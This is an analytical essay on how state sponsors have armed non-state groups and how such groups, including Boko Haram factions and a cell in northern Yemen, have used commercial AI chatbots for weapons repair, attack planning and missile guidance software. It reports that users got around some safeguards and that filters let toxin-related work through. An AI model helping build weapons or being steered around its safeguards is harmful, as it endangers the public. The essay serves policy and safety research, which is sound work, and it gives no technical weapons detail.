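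Libya made its last payment to the IRA in January 1990 and was soon telling other governments that it had nothing to do with the group. The Irish Department of Foreign Affairs brief *Libya and the Provisional IRA* (1991) noted that Libyan weapons were still killing people in Northern Ireland, almost five years after the last successful delivery. A sponsor can stop sending money and close its training camps, but it can't take back weapons it has delivered, so its best chance to restrain a group is before it hands anything over.

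### Iran, Hezbollah and the Houthis

Iran's Revolutionary Guards, a military force separate from the regular army, founded Hezbollah in 1982, and the group still relies on Iran more than forty years later. Bassam and Gebeily (2026), in *Hezbollah readies for new regional war with funds from Iran, sources say*, report that two wars with Israel since 2024 have killed thousands of Hezbollah's fighters and destroyed much of its arsenal. Hezbollah has been rearming since June, partly by producing drones, and their sources say Iran has sent tens of millions of dollars to help.

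According to the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2024), Hezbollah also trains Houthi fighters in Yemen and southern Lebanon and helps them assemble weapons. Armed groups in Iraq have trained the Houthis too. A state's support for one group can therefore spread hands-on skill to others without the state sending all the instructors itself.

Iran has smuggled weapons to the Houthis since at least 2009, and by 2015 was sending missile components for them to assemble in Yemen, according to The Iran Primer's *Houthi Explainer*. The Houthis also captured large stocks of weapons from the Yemeni army (Abdelrahman 2026, *How Seized Stockpiles, Iran and Chinese Parts Built the Houthis' Missile*). Like the Islamic State, they seized some of what they needed from a state, but they also had a government willing to keep supplying them.

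Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons, examined more than 800 components that anti-Houthi forces had seized at sea. *Houthis expand arsenal with drones and missiles from Iran* (AlTaher, 2026) summarizes the results. The Houthis had only old Soviet missiles in 2014, and the seizures showed that they now had at least ten types. The missiles came in parts, and labels showed which system each part belonged to, using the missiles' Iranian names rather than their Houthi ones. A researcher says in The Jerusalem Post's *Houthis expand Red Sea threat with Iranian weapons, foreign tech* that some missiles came as kits with assembly instructions.

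Assembly instructions, which a chatbot could write, were a small part of what Iran provided. Only 5 percent of the components came from Iran, and the rest came from 16 other countries and territories. Iran's main contribution was working designs, knowledge of which parts to use, and the ability to gather those parts and smuggle them into Yemen. AI might one day help a group with some of the design, but the group would still need to obtain the parts and find out, probably through many failures, whether the design worked.

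Iran also seems to think the Houthis still need training. Michael and Hafezi (2026), in *Exclusive-Iran flew IRGC commanders, missile gear to Yemen's Houthis, sources say*, report that Iran flew commanders, advisers and missile equipment to Yemen in July 2026. One of their sources said the commanders went partly to train the Houthis on new missiles, and that the same plane carried gold to fund the group, according to Ya Libnan's *Iran flew IRGC commanders, missile gear to Yemen’s Houthis* (2026). The reports come from anonymous sources and from the Houthis' enemies, and Britain's representative at the United Nations treated the military cargo as still unverified.

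The UN panel concluded in 2024 that the Houthis could not develop and produce most of their advanced weapons without outside help. That may be changing, as Conflict Armament Research has found that they now use Iranian technology as the basis for their own research, according to the Jerusalem Post. But they reached this point only after more than a decade of Iranian support, while governing much of Yemen.

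The Houthis' new weapons gave them a reach that few armed groups have had. They sank two cargo ships in July 2025 and hit Israel's main airport with a missile, according to the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2025). The panel reports that traffic through the Suez Canal fell by 70 percent as shipping companies avoided the Red Sea. The average cost of shipping a container rose from $1,660 in 2023 to nearly $6,000 in 2024.

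These attacks on shipping did mostly economic damage, and they killed far fewer people than al-Qaeda did on September 11 without weapons from any state. Iran mainly gave the Houthis range and the ability to keep attacking after American and Israeli air strikes. A group that wants to kill thousands of people in one day may not need either.

### No known transfer of a CBRN weapon

There is no publicly documented case of a state giving a non-state group a CBRN weapon to cause mass casualties. A transfer could have stayed secret, especially if the group never used the weapon. But in the best-known attacks, Aum made its own sarin, the Islamic State made its own mustard agent, and the anthrax in the 2001 letters probably came from a research laboratory.

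Libya's list of what it gave the IRA ranges from pistols to anti-aircraft missiles, but includes nothing chemical, biological or nuclear. This is only modest evidence of restraint, because the British suspected that Libya was withholding information, and Libya may not have had such weapons to give in the mid-1980s. Iran has shared some of its most advanced conventional weapons with the Houthis, including a medium-range ballistic missile, so any restraint over chemical, biological or nuclear weapons doesn't come from general caution about arming them.

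During the Cold War, American officials feared that the Soviet Union or China might smuggle a nuclear weapon into the United States. Litwak (2016), in *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism*, finds no sign in the available evidence, including some archives, that either government seriously considered it. They seem not to have been tempted even though they could have used their own agents, whom they controlled much better than a sponsor controls an armed group.

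Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of dependence on states, as the National Academies concluded in 2024. Litwak likewise argues that every route to a bomb depends on something a state does or neglects to do. A group can't produce the nuclear material for a bomb itself. In 2016, nine states had nuclear weapons, and about two dozen countries held such material in civilian stocks.

Experts disagree about whether a group that stole the material for a nuclear bomb could build one. Litwak (2011), in *Global Terrorism and Nuclear Proliferation after 9/11*, cites Stephen Younger, a former weapons designer, who wrote that building a bomb "still requires the resources of a nation-state". The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) argues that technically skilled terrorists could make a simple one.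 If Younger is right, advice from AI would leave a group far short of a weapon. If the Center is right, advice could help a group that already had the material, but getting the material would still be the main obstacle.

### Would the sponsor get caught?

The political scientists Lieber and Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, tried to measure one reason states hold back, the risk of being identified. A state would gain from giving terrorists a nuclear weapon only if it could stay anonymous, because leaders who didn't care about retaliation could use the weapon themselves. The decision therefore depends largely on how likely investigators would be to identify the group and then the state behind it.

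Nobody has carried out a nuclear terrorist attack, so Lieber and Press studied a decade of ordinary terrorist incidents from the Global Terrorism Database. They checked how often the group responsible was identified, and whether that was more common in deadlier attacks.

| Attacks | Share traced to the perpetrators |
|---|---|
| Up to 4 deaths, worldwide | 40% |
| More than 100 deaths, worldwide | 73% |
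| Ten or more deaths, in the United States or a major ally | 97% |

Governments put more effort into solving the worst attacks, and a nuclear attack would lead to the largest investigation in history. The Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, a summary by the same two researchers, says that investigators solve most cases through ordinary means such as intercepted calls, informants and tips from allies. They therefore wouldn't have to rely on scientific analysis of the bomb's material.

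The step from identifying the group to identifying its sponsor relies on reasoning rather than a similar count. Few countries sponsor terrorism, and most groups have only one or two sponsors. A government would entrust a nuclear weapon only to a group it had worked with for years, and other governments would probably know about that relationship. Lieber and Press think it absurd that Pakistan would trust Hezbollah with its survival, or that Iran would trust Lashkar-e-Taiba, a group based in Pakistan. They also argued in 2013 that Pakistan was the only sponsor of terrorism with nuclear weapons or enough material to make one.

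In the worldwide data, more than a quarter of the deadliest attacks remained unsolved, so the argument is weaker for a target with less capable intelligence services or fewer powerful allies. The figures also apply less well to a group working for a nuclear sponsor, which would have a strong reason to stay silent, whereas the groups in the database often wanted people to know what they had done.

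But the risk of discovery can deter a sponsor even when discovery isn't certain. Suppose investigators had a 97 percent chance of identifying the group and a hypothetical 80 percent chance of then identifying its sponsor. The sponsor would face about a 78 percent chance of discovery. Few leaders would accept that risk if discovery would probably end their government.

Libya's experience supports part of this. In early 1986, Irish police found ammunition in boxes marked "Libyan Armed Forces". The Eksund's cargo the following year had most of its serial numbers and other marks removed, according to a document in the National Archives, Ireland (1987). Investigators still traced it to Libya, and a crew member told them about the earlier shipments. Libya therefore failed to hide its role in a large transfer, even though it tried.

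Yet after the police found the marked boxes, Libya sent two more shipments and loaded the Eksund. Gaddafi evidently thought he could bear the consequences of giving the IRA conventional weapons. Iran seems to have made a similar judgment about the Houthis. Both the chance of discovery and the expected punishment deter sponsors, and the punishment for a nuclear attack would be far worse than anything Libya faced over the IRA.

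### Replies to Lieber and Press

In a 2013 review for the scholarly network H-Diplo (*Article Review 25*), nuclear security researcher Christine Leah found the argument persuasive. She agreed that a nuclear weapon might be easier to trace than ordinary arms, because it could come from far fewer places. But she noted that this assumes a government supplied the material, rather than an individual such as A.Q. Khan, a senior figure in Pakistan's nuclear program whose network sent nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The threat of retaliation deters someone like him much less, because his country would suffer most of the punishment.

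The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation accepted that a deliberate transfer was very unlikely but thought this fairly obvious, since it is hard to imagine a sane government giving a nuclear weapon to a group it can't fully control. Its main worry was that terrorists might steal nuclear material, and it warned readers not to treat a study of deliberate transfers as reassurance about theft. Lieber and Press make a narrower claim than some of their admirers suggested, so this is more a criticism of how others used their work than of the work itself.

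Litwak, a former White House adviser on nonproliferation, also considers leakage more likely than a deliberate transfer, and in 2011 he worried most about Russia and Pakistan. Khan's network operated for about 15 years, and Khan said the Pakistani government had not authorized it. If that is true, even a government with strong reasons to guard its nuclear secrets failed to do so. Khan's known customers were states, however, so the case does not show that a terrorist group could benefit in the same way.

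Leakage also makes retaliation harder to justify. Since 2006 the United States has threatened to hold any state that helps terrorists get nuclear weapons "fully accountable". Litwak notes that the United States has not made clear what this would mean for a country that was merely careless. A harsh threat might encourage better security, but might also make a government less willing to cooperate with the United States on protecting its nuclear material.

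Litwak sees two exceptions to the rule that states won't hand over nuclear weapons. A government about to fall might decide it had nothing left to lose. US intelligence suggested in 2002 that Saddam Hussein might do this. A poor government might sell a weapon. North Korea has sold missiles and drugs, and it helped Syria build a nuclear reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007. Lieber and Press left North Korea off their list of suspects because they did not count it as a sponsor of terrorism. It is now on the American list of sponsors, so by that measure Pakistan is no longer the only suspect.

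No known example of either exception involves a terrorist group. Both still matter, because the case for restraint depends on a government expecting to survive and having something to lose.

The argument may also be weaker for biological weapons, which Lieber and Press did not study. The FBI took almost seven years to settle on a suspect for the anthrax letters, and Japanese authorities didn't notice Aum's first biological attacks. A sponsor might reasonably think it had a better chance of hiding its part in an outbreak than in a nuclear explosion. States may have held back biological weapons for other reasons, such as the danger that a disease would spread to their own people.

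### Control, dependence and local support

A weapon also gives its owner power over the sponsor. Leah asks why a government would share nuclear weapons, which bring status and protection, when it could keep a group manageable by supplying conventional arms. Even a heavily supported group can act independently of its sponsor. The Houthis made a deal with Saudi Arabia in 2019, years before Iran repaired its relations with the kingdom, and AlTaher reports that they played only a small part in Iran's 2026 war with the United States and Israel.

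Armed groups can also pass weapons on to groups the sponsor did not intend to arm. In 2024, the UN panel cited confidential sources who said the Houthis had agreed to give drones and explosive devices to al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen and to train its fighters. It is unclear whether Iran minded. If the weapon were nuclear or biological, a second transfer like this could be disastrous even for a sponsor that had chosen its original client carefully.

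A group that depends on a sponsor's continued support also has reason to be cautious, because it has to consider what the sponsor will tolerate. Leah doubts that terrorists would want to lose their sponsors by provoking massive retaliation against them. Hezbollah would be in serious trouble without Iran, which recently gave it about $200 million for displaced families as well as money for weapons.

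Many groups also need support from the people they claim to fight for. Litwak writes that before the mid-1990s, many experts believed nationalist groups such as the IRA avoided mass killing because it would turn their supporters against them. The unused Semtex fits this view, although good police work and a shortage of skilled bombers could also explain it. The British dossier gives a small example of the same concern. After IRA members killed a young woman in Northern Ireland in 1988, the group admitted that they had attacked the wrong car.

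Fear of losing local support doesn't always prevent mass killing, because some groups' supporters approve of it and other groups have hardly any supporters to lose. Aum killed strangers for a leader who expected the apocalypse. Al-Qaeda wanted to kill thousands even though it relied on the Taliban for shelter. The September 11 attacks led to the Taliban's removal from power, which suggests that a host can badly misjudge what a group it shelters will do.

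### What restrains a group that gets its help from AI

If a group without a sponsor used an AI model's advice to plan an attack, the victim might have no government to punish and no territory to attack in return. Lieber and Press's reason for optimism would then not apply, because it depends on a state deciding that the risk to itself is too great. The victim could still go after the group, but the threat of punishment does little to deter people who expect to die or who can't be found.

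A model also has no borders or alliances to protect and no reason of its own to limit what a group does with its advice, but its developer has reasons to do so, including the law, its reputation and its staff's wish to prevent mass killing. The company can refuse requests, monitor use, close accounts and report people to the police. Sponsors sometimes inform on their clients too. In 1992, 19 years after its first shipment to the IRA, Libya gave Britain the names of IRA members it had trained, though most turned out to be aliases. A company could report a suspicious conversation on the day it noticed it.

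A sponsor usually knows who its clients are and what they want, because it has met and trained them. An AI developer may see only a series of technical questions from someone using a false name. A developer that releases a model's weights can also lose its chance to intervene, because it can't recall the model, just as Libya couldn't recall its rifles.

Kempkey and colleagues suggest that AI could shorten the decades of training and funding that states have needed to build networks of armed allies. They are less confident in this than in their other claims about terrorism, because nobody has yet seen AI make such cooperation possible. They also suggest that faster decisions and autonomous weapons could leave sponsors less able to restrain the groups they support.

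But a group that used AI to replace one of its sponsor's contributions would not necessarily escape the sponsor's control. Even if AI taught the Houthis everything that Iran's instructors could, they would still depend on Iran for missile parts and money, which Iran could threaten to cut off if they planned an attack it opposed. AI advice would do more to remove restraint on a group that had no sponsor, needed few materials and did not care what the public thought.

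## How armed groups in Nigeria and Yemen have used AI

Until 2026, most public evidence about armed groups' use of AI came from what they and their supporters posted online, so it was mainly about propaganda. In July 2026 Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge University, published a study of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in northeastern Nigeria. Former members told her that commanders consulted chatbots before, during and after attacks. In September Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported that a group in Yemen had used Claude to write guidance software for missiles.

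Both cases involve conventional weapons, and nobody has shown that AI made an attack on the scale of September 11 possible. Neither group relied on AI alone. Boko Haram learned to use it from the Islamic State, and the people in Yemen may have belonged to a group that Iran arms.

### Boko Haram's AI units

Juelich conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of both of Boko Haram's main factions, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The factions are Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which is aligned with the Islamic State, and its rival, usually known as JAS. ADF Magazine describes the interviewees as mid-level commanders and technical specialists. They said the factions used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to plan attacks, identify and repair weapons, improve explosive devices, and work out why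 an operation had gone badly.

Weapons advice is the clearest example of AI replacing a human expert. Boko Haram gets much of its equipment by raiding the Nigerian army, and its fighters don't always know how to use what they capture. On the Lawfare podcast *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence* (Byman, Bacon and Juelich, 2026), Juelich said that commanders used to ask the Islamic State about unfamiliar weapons and wait for an answer online or a visit from a trainer, but now ask a model and get help immediately.

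Both factions set up special units that put questions to the models, turned the answers into advice for commanders, and trained other people. The units also managed the accounts and paid subscriptions, with help from Islamic State contacts outside Nigeria. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools and had to pass their questions up the ranks. Juelich says the leaders also restrict phones and internet access in this way, because they hold the group together partly by force and don't trust their foot soldiers.

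CounterVortex's *Nigerian jihadists turn to AI*, relaying a report by The New Humanitarian, says the factions chose trusted bomb-makers, gun specialists and engineers for the units. This fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's expectation that AI will be most useful to people who already know enough to catch its mistakes. The users did find mistakes, and one told Juelich that they sometimes had to "supplement with our brain". They also thought they could have got much more out of the models with more technical experts of their own.

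These arrangements may outlast one commander's enthusiasm. If an air strike killed a faction's best AI user, the unit would still have its accounts, laptops and several trained people, whereas the Islamic State's chemical program had no such reserve of experts.

### Training from the Islamic State

Former ISWAP members described repeated training sessions between 2023 and 2025, led by foreign operatives who came to the group's camps. About 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters attended one session. One interviewee said the trainers "assembled the top people in a room" and demonstrated AI tools with a projector, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. The trainers also supplied laptops, set up accounts and answered questions afterward. Former JAS members said their faction was also trained, through different jihadist contacts.

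Another armed group gave Boko Haram instructors, equipment and continuing advice, much as a state sponsor might have. Nobody has reported that a government was involved. Boko Haram therefore didn't need a state to adopt AI, but its factions still brought in teachers from abroad, even though they had access to products designed for anyone to use.

AI skills also seem much easier to pass on than weapons skills. The Islamic State seems to have passed its chemical weapons skills abroad only once, in the failed Sydney plot. A class on chatbots requires no laboratory or dangerous materials, and a student who gets something wrong can try again in seconds. Juelich thinks AI skills are now spreading along the same routes armed groups have long used to share weapons skills and battlefield tactics.

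The trainers did need somewhere safe to teach, and ISWAP could gather dozens of its leaders in one place because it controls territory. Tricia Bacon, a terrorism scholar at American University who had recently visited Somalia, told the podcast that al-Shabaab, the jihadist group there, seems to be behind the Nigerians in using AI. American air strikes have made it wary of phones and the internet, which could reveal where its members are. Al-Shabaab is also spreading drone skills that some of its members learned from the Houthis in Yemen, and Bacon doubts that any organization can easily absorb two new technologies at once.

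In Mogadishu, the Somali capital, the government has gained more from AI than al-Shabaab has. Its cameras use AI to monitor vehicles, license plates and drivers, and Bacon says they have greatly reduced the group's ability to use car bombs. She says she doesn't know everything al-Shabaab is doing, and thinks pressure may yet push it to use AI more. But the contrast with Nigeria suggests that sanctuary helps a group adopt AI. If so, a state that shelters a group, or is too weak to expel it, gives it an advantage that AI can't replace, and the group's use of AI may depend on that advantage.

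### What the interviews can establish

Juelich had studied Boko Haram for almost a decade, and she told reporters that she had to build a lot of trust before people would talk, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026). She spoke to many of the 27 interviewees more than once, which gave her a chance to check their stories. Members of two rival factions also gave her similar accounts. The interviewees are therefore unlikely to have invented the AI units or the foreign trainers.

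The former members' claims about results are less certain. They said AI had made their bombs more powerful and their attacks better coordinated. One fighter recalled a battle in which the group sent 200 men and lost 60, and said AI had taught them that 20 would sometimes be enough. He may be right, but the foreign operatives who taught them to use AI could also have taught them about bombs and tactics, and the fighters could have learned from years of their own mistakes. Former members may not know which of these caused any improvement. They may also exaggerate what the group could do, or play down their own part in it.

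Juelich did not measure how much AI improved Boko Haram's capabilities, and she does not say that it enabled any attack the group could not have carried out otherwise. To measure the effect, a researcher would need to compare the group's attacks before and after it adopted AI, or compare them with those of a similar group that had not adopted it. Even then, it would be difficult to separate the effect of AI from that of new weapons or changes in the Nigerian army.

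Some of the accounts describe deadly failures. Several people died in experiments with explosives after apparently following a model's instructions. Juelich could not tell whether the instructions were wrong or the people had carried them out badly. ISWAP also used AI to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so that its fighters could cross the trenches the army had dug around towns and army bases. Eighteen fighters died in training, and eight made the jump.

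A former member told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." The motorcycle training suggests that this is only partly true. A model could explain the jump, but the fighters still had to learn it by practicing. Juelich says the trenches are no longer the obstacle they were, so the group eventually succeeded, but it lost 18 people, which few organizations would accept. A leader willing to accept such losses can overcome some practical problems without a good teacher. This would be harder in a weapons laboratory, where each death could deprive the group of a specialist it had taken years to find.

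Sources differ on the dates of the interviews, which matter because AI has improved so quickly. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) says that Juelich conducted them in 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) says 2025 and 2026. Juelich told the podcast that her interviews "cover" 2023 to about the middle of 2025. She was answering companies that said their safeguards had improved since the period she studied, so she probably meant when the events described took place, not when she held the interviews. Either way, the former members were talking about models at least a year older than the current ones. Getting the same help from the most careful companies may be harder today than the findings suggest, but a group that succeeded might get better help.

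Boko Haram's use of AI has remained conventional. Some former members said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons in the past, and some were open to the idea. Juelich treats this as a warning. It is evidence of interest, which affects how often groups attempt such attacks, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that AI brought the group closer to such a weapon.

### Missile software in northern Yemen

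Juelich relied on people's recollections of using AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) draws on the company's records of how people used its models between December 2025 and August 2026. One case is a "cell" in northern Yemen that was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometers, and a family of missiles including a hypersonic design.

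The cell used Claude in place of human software engineers. Its members ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. The software was meant to steer the weapons and keep them stable in flight. People in Nigeria and Yemen got around some of the AI companies' safeguards, though Claude refused many of the Yemeni requests.

The cell's plans went far beyond what Anthropic knows it built, and Anthropic has no evidence that it fielded a working weapon. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, but the test seems to have failed, and within hours its members were asking Claude why. No test of either longer-range project has been reported. Anthropic says it could see only part of the work, so the cell may have been further along than the records show, or much of the program may have existed only on a computer.

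Anthropic closed the accounts it could link to the cell and shared what it knew with governments and other companies. By then the cell had built simulation tools that it could run without Claude or an internet connection, so closing the accounts could not stop it from using them.

### Were they Houthis?

Anthropic says where the cell was and what it was working on, but not who employed it. The Houthis are the obvious suspects because they govern northern Yemen and have a large missile program, but Anthropic does not name them, so attributing the cell to them is an inference. The description would also fit Iranian specialists working in Yemen or a private team hoping to sell its designs.

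Another case in the report shows how little chat records can reveal about sponsorship. A team in Russia used Claude to build software for a swarm of attack drones. Anthropic concluded that the members were probably freelancers, not part of the Russian state. They said they had received money from Russia's Ministry of Defense, among others, but Anthropic could not verify this. The team may or may not have had a state sponsor, and its conversations with Claude would look much the same either way.

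The link to the Houthis is nevertheless plausible. If the cell was theirs, a group that Iran already supplies with missiles was also using AI, presumably because Iran's help didn't cover everything the group wanted. AI would then be adding to state support, which is roughly what one would expect if AI is most useful to groups that already have hardware, test sites and experienced people.

The Houthis might also want AI so that they can rely less on Iran. They have already hit Israel's main airport with a missile, so a range of 2,000 kilometers would not be new to them, but designing their own missile might be. A sponsor can refuse to share guidance software, or share it only in a form that the recipient can't change. A group that could write its own would have one less reason to ask its sponsor for permission. The Houthis would still depend on Iran for parts.

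Even if the cell had no connection to the Houthis, it would be a poor example of a group working without help from whoever governs the area. People who test-fire rockets need open land and some confidence that nobody will arrest them. In northern Yemen, that probably means the Houthis either approve or don't mind, so the cell seems to have had something close to sanctuary.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, published in July 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organization, Byman and the computer scientist V. S. Subrahmanian consider how state sponsors might use AI. They suggest that it could let a government such as Iran's give armed groups technical help that the government can easily deny. But they also expect sponsors to be careful, partly because a group with advanced AI might develop capabilities that its sponsor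 did not anticipate or want. The Yemen case suggests a problem with relying on this restraint, because Claude is a commercial product and the cell did not need a government to give it access.

### Where AI has replaced more of the state

The people in Anthropic's weapons-development cases already had expertise in the hardware they were writing software for and access to it. Claude saved them time and labor. Anthropic does not describe anyone using a chatbot to build a missile without that expertise and access.

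Anthropic makes a much stronger claim about hacking, which is that AI has "collapsed" the gap in labor and tools that used to separate state-sponsored operations from individuals. A political activist, several criminals and a Russian espionage operator each ran campaigns against many victims that Anthropic says would have needed many skilled people only a year earlier. The company judges that an attack's sophistication is now weak evidence of who is behind it.

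If this is right, AI has already replaced much of what a state gives a hacker. Hacking is mostly writing and running software, so a model that can do both can do most of a hacker's work. A missile also needs software, but that software has to work in a physical object that someone has obtained, assembled and tested, as the Yemen cell learned when its rocket failed. The hacking cases are therefore a bad guide to how quickly AI could replace a sponsor's help with physical weapons, though they may be a good guide to the parts of a weapons program that are done on a computer.

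Terrorist groups have made surprisingly little use of this opportunity. According to *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, 2026), nobody has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organization, despite years of warnings from presidents and prime ministers. Easier access to a capability doesn't necessarily lead groups to adopt it.

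### Five biology cases

Anthropic also described five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could help with medicines and vaccines but might also help someone make a biological weapon. The company does not say that any of the scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries. None of the cases involved an armed group, and most of the scientists had links to state institutions or state funding.

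Claude's contribution varied widely across the cases. In one, a filter blocked every request related to a grant application for work on a virus at a military research institute, although Claude later helped edit some of the project's papers. In another, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with older, weaker models over several weeks. Anthropic judged that this person got limited help, mainly with analyzing data and planning studies. In a third, Claude Opus 5, a much newer model, drafted an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The other two cases involved toxins, mostly for medical purposes, and the filters let nearly all of this work through.

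The company also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states. It found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. It calls its findings evidence of persistent efforts by state-linked researchers to use its models, "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude."

These cases are weak evidence about what a non-state actor could do with AI. The scientists already had training, colleagues and, in several cases, laboratories, the things Aum's biologists and al-Qaeda lacked. AI sped up work that a state was already paying for. If anything, they suggest that AI could widen the gap between scientists with state backing and everyone else, because people with laboratories can act on better advice immediately.

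They are more relevant to leakage. A state laboratory that works faster may train more people in dangerous techniques and produce more dangerous material. An insider could misuse either, as the FBI believes Bruce Ivins did. Anthropic's evidence doesn't show that this has happened with any of the five projects.

The filters were also designed mainly to stop novices from recreating known biological weapons. Anthropic admits that the filters can't reliably detect the intent of an expert working on something new. It now thinks the safest approach is to offer the most advanced biological help only to users whose identity and institution it has checked. A trained scientist who joined an armed group might therefore get more from a current model than a beginner could, partly by asking questions that look like normal research.

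### Plots by individuals

The evidence on people acting alone or in small cells is different, because many of them end up in court. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that law enforcement described the January 2025 explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas as the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to build an explosive device. That May, a 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, used AI to write a manifesto and prepare for a stabbing at a school. In June, New York police arrested a man for throwing a homemade bomb onto subway tracks, and he told them he had "used AI" to help make it.

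*AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) collected such cases in a database and found a notable rise that year. The perpetrators used AI to learn about explosives and secrecy, create images of the attacks they were planning, and get personalized advice on which they could ask follow-up questions. Broekaert and Webber compare this with earlier plotters' use of internet forums and messaging apps. DW lists attacks or foiled plots involving AI in the United States, Canada, Israel, Finland, France and Austria, but notes that the AI's exact role is often hard to know because security agencies don't release the information.

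A rise in cases involving AI doesn't show that AI is making attackers more capable. Several hundred million more people use chatbots now than a few years ago, and some of them will be planning violence. *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025) predicted that AI would turn up more often in terrorism investigations for this reason alone, as search engines do. To learn whether AI made a difference, investigators would have to find out what the suspect could have done without it.

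A bombing in Delhi in November 2025 shows how hard it can be to tell how much AI helped an attacker. According to the CSIS brief, Indian prosecutors said in May 2026 that the main suspect, who had links to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, had learned about making a weapon from ChatGPT and YouTube. ChatGPT may only have saved him time if YouTube covered the same material, but it may have been essential if it helped him with something he couldn't work out from the videos. The quoted part of the charge sheet doesn't show which was the case.

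The most extensive use of AI documented so far is by Boko Haram, a large organization with its own specialists. Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism law for the British government, expected in 2025 that gains from AI would be "incremental rather than dramatic" and would probably matter more to lone attackers than to organized groups, Computer Weekly reports. That was reasonable, because a lone attacker has nobody else to ask. But an organization can train people, compare answers from several models and test the suggestions. Most lone plotters have neither the time nor the space to do this, and no colleague to check the answers.

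### Have the skeptics been proved wrong?

Wells wrote in September 2025 that armed groups had taken up AI slowly, in an experimental and disorganized way. He found no public case in which AI had given someone a capability that would have been hard to get by other means. He noted that it was unclear whether two of the three violent incidents he discussed were terrorism.

Juelich's study is strong evidence against the first claim, at least for Nigeria. Her interviewees described organized training that began in 2023, two years before Wells wrote. He had reviewed the public evidence fairly, but Boko Haram had not published anything about the training. Glazzard and colleagues had the same problem. A note to their article, which came out less than two months before Juelich's study, cites the terrorism scholar Thomas Hegghammer, who had observed that jihadis did not seem to be using generative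 AI and thought they had no operational need for it. Armed groups have good reason to publicize their propaganda and hide their planning, so researchers who look online for how these groups use AI will find mostly propaganda.

Glazzard and colleagues explain their skepticism by arguing that terrorists prefer technologies that are cheap, easy to get, simple and reliable. This theory fits the Nigerian evidence better than their conclusion does. They acknowledge that chatbots meet the first three conditions, and Boko Haram seems to have found them reliable enough. They also point out that few people have internet access in some of the countries worst affected by terrorism, such as Chad, where only 13 percent are online. But Boko Haram needed only a few people with access, who could pass the answers on to everyone else.

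Their claim that AI has made terrorists more efficient without giving them new abilities is better supported. Armed groups did everything Juelich's interviewees described before chatbots existed. Boko Haram could already make bombs, use captured weapons and plan raids, and it could ask the Islamic State when it didn't know how to do something. AI gave it quicker answers, and Wells could fairly argue that help that used to arrive more slowly was not "difficult to obtain via other means".

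Speed can still matter a great deal in a war, because a captured weapon is no threat until someone can use it. The CSIS brief, which predicts that the effects of AI will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", adds that small improvements are important when a capable group already carries out many attacks. In a hypothetical example, a group that carries out 200 attacks a year and kills an average of five people in each would kill 50 more people a year if AI made every attack 5 percent deadlier, and no single attack would look unusual. The brief doesn't mention Boko Haram, but the group is close to the kind it describes, and Byman told Juelich on the podcast that her research was "groundbreaking".

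Glazzard and colleagues also warn against exaggerating the threat. Money and attention devoted to AI-enabled terrorism are not available for other dangers, and they recall that fear of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction helped to justify the invasion of Iraq. This is a good reason to interpret the new evidence carefully, but not to wait for a catastrophe before taking the Nigerian training camps seriously. Klempner (2026) is more worried, arguing in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* that frontier models are making it easier for people who want to cause mass harm to learn how. The cases made public so far give this view only limited support, because the users who gained the most from AI were already knowledgeable specialists.

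The Yemen case comes closest to refuting Wells's second claim. Few armed groups can hire engineers to write missile guidance software, so a model that could write it would give them a capability they could hardly get elsewhere. But the only known test seems to have failed, and if the cell was Houthi, it could also turn to Iran for help with missiles.

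## Trials of people working with and without AI

The cases from Nigeria and Yemen don't show what the same people could have done without AI. Researchers try to measure this with uplift trials, in which they give two groups the same task, let only one group use AI, and compare the results. They assign people to the groups at random, so that the groups differ only by chance in talent and experience. The group without AI can still use the internet, because an attacker would have it too.

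Participants in most early trials produced a written plan. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of the nonprofit's assessment of seven AI companies, lists only one trial, by Anthropic. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. A plan that a grader rates highly can still fail in the laboratory, so these trials could not settle the argument about hands-on skill.

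### 153 beginners in a laboratory

Active Site, a research nonprofit in Massachusetts, ran a much larger trial from June to August 2025 and published it in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots. In the trial, 153 people attempted five low-risk tasks that together model the laboratory work of making a virus. Most were undergraduates. About half came from biological fields, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

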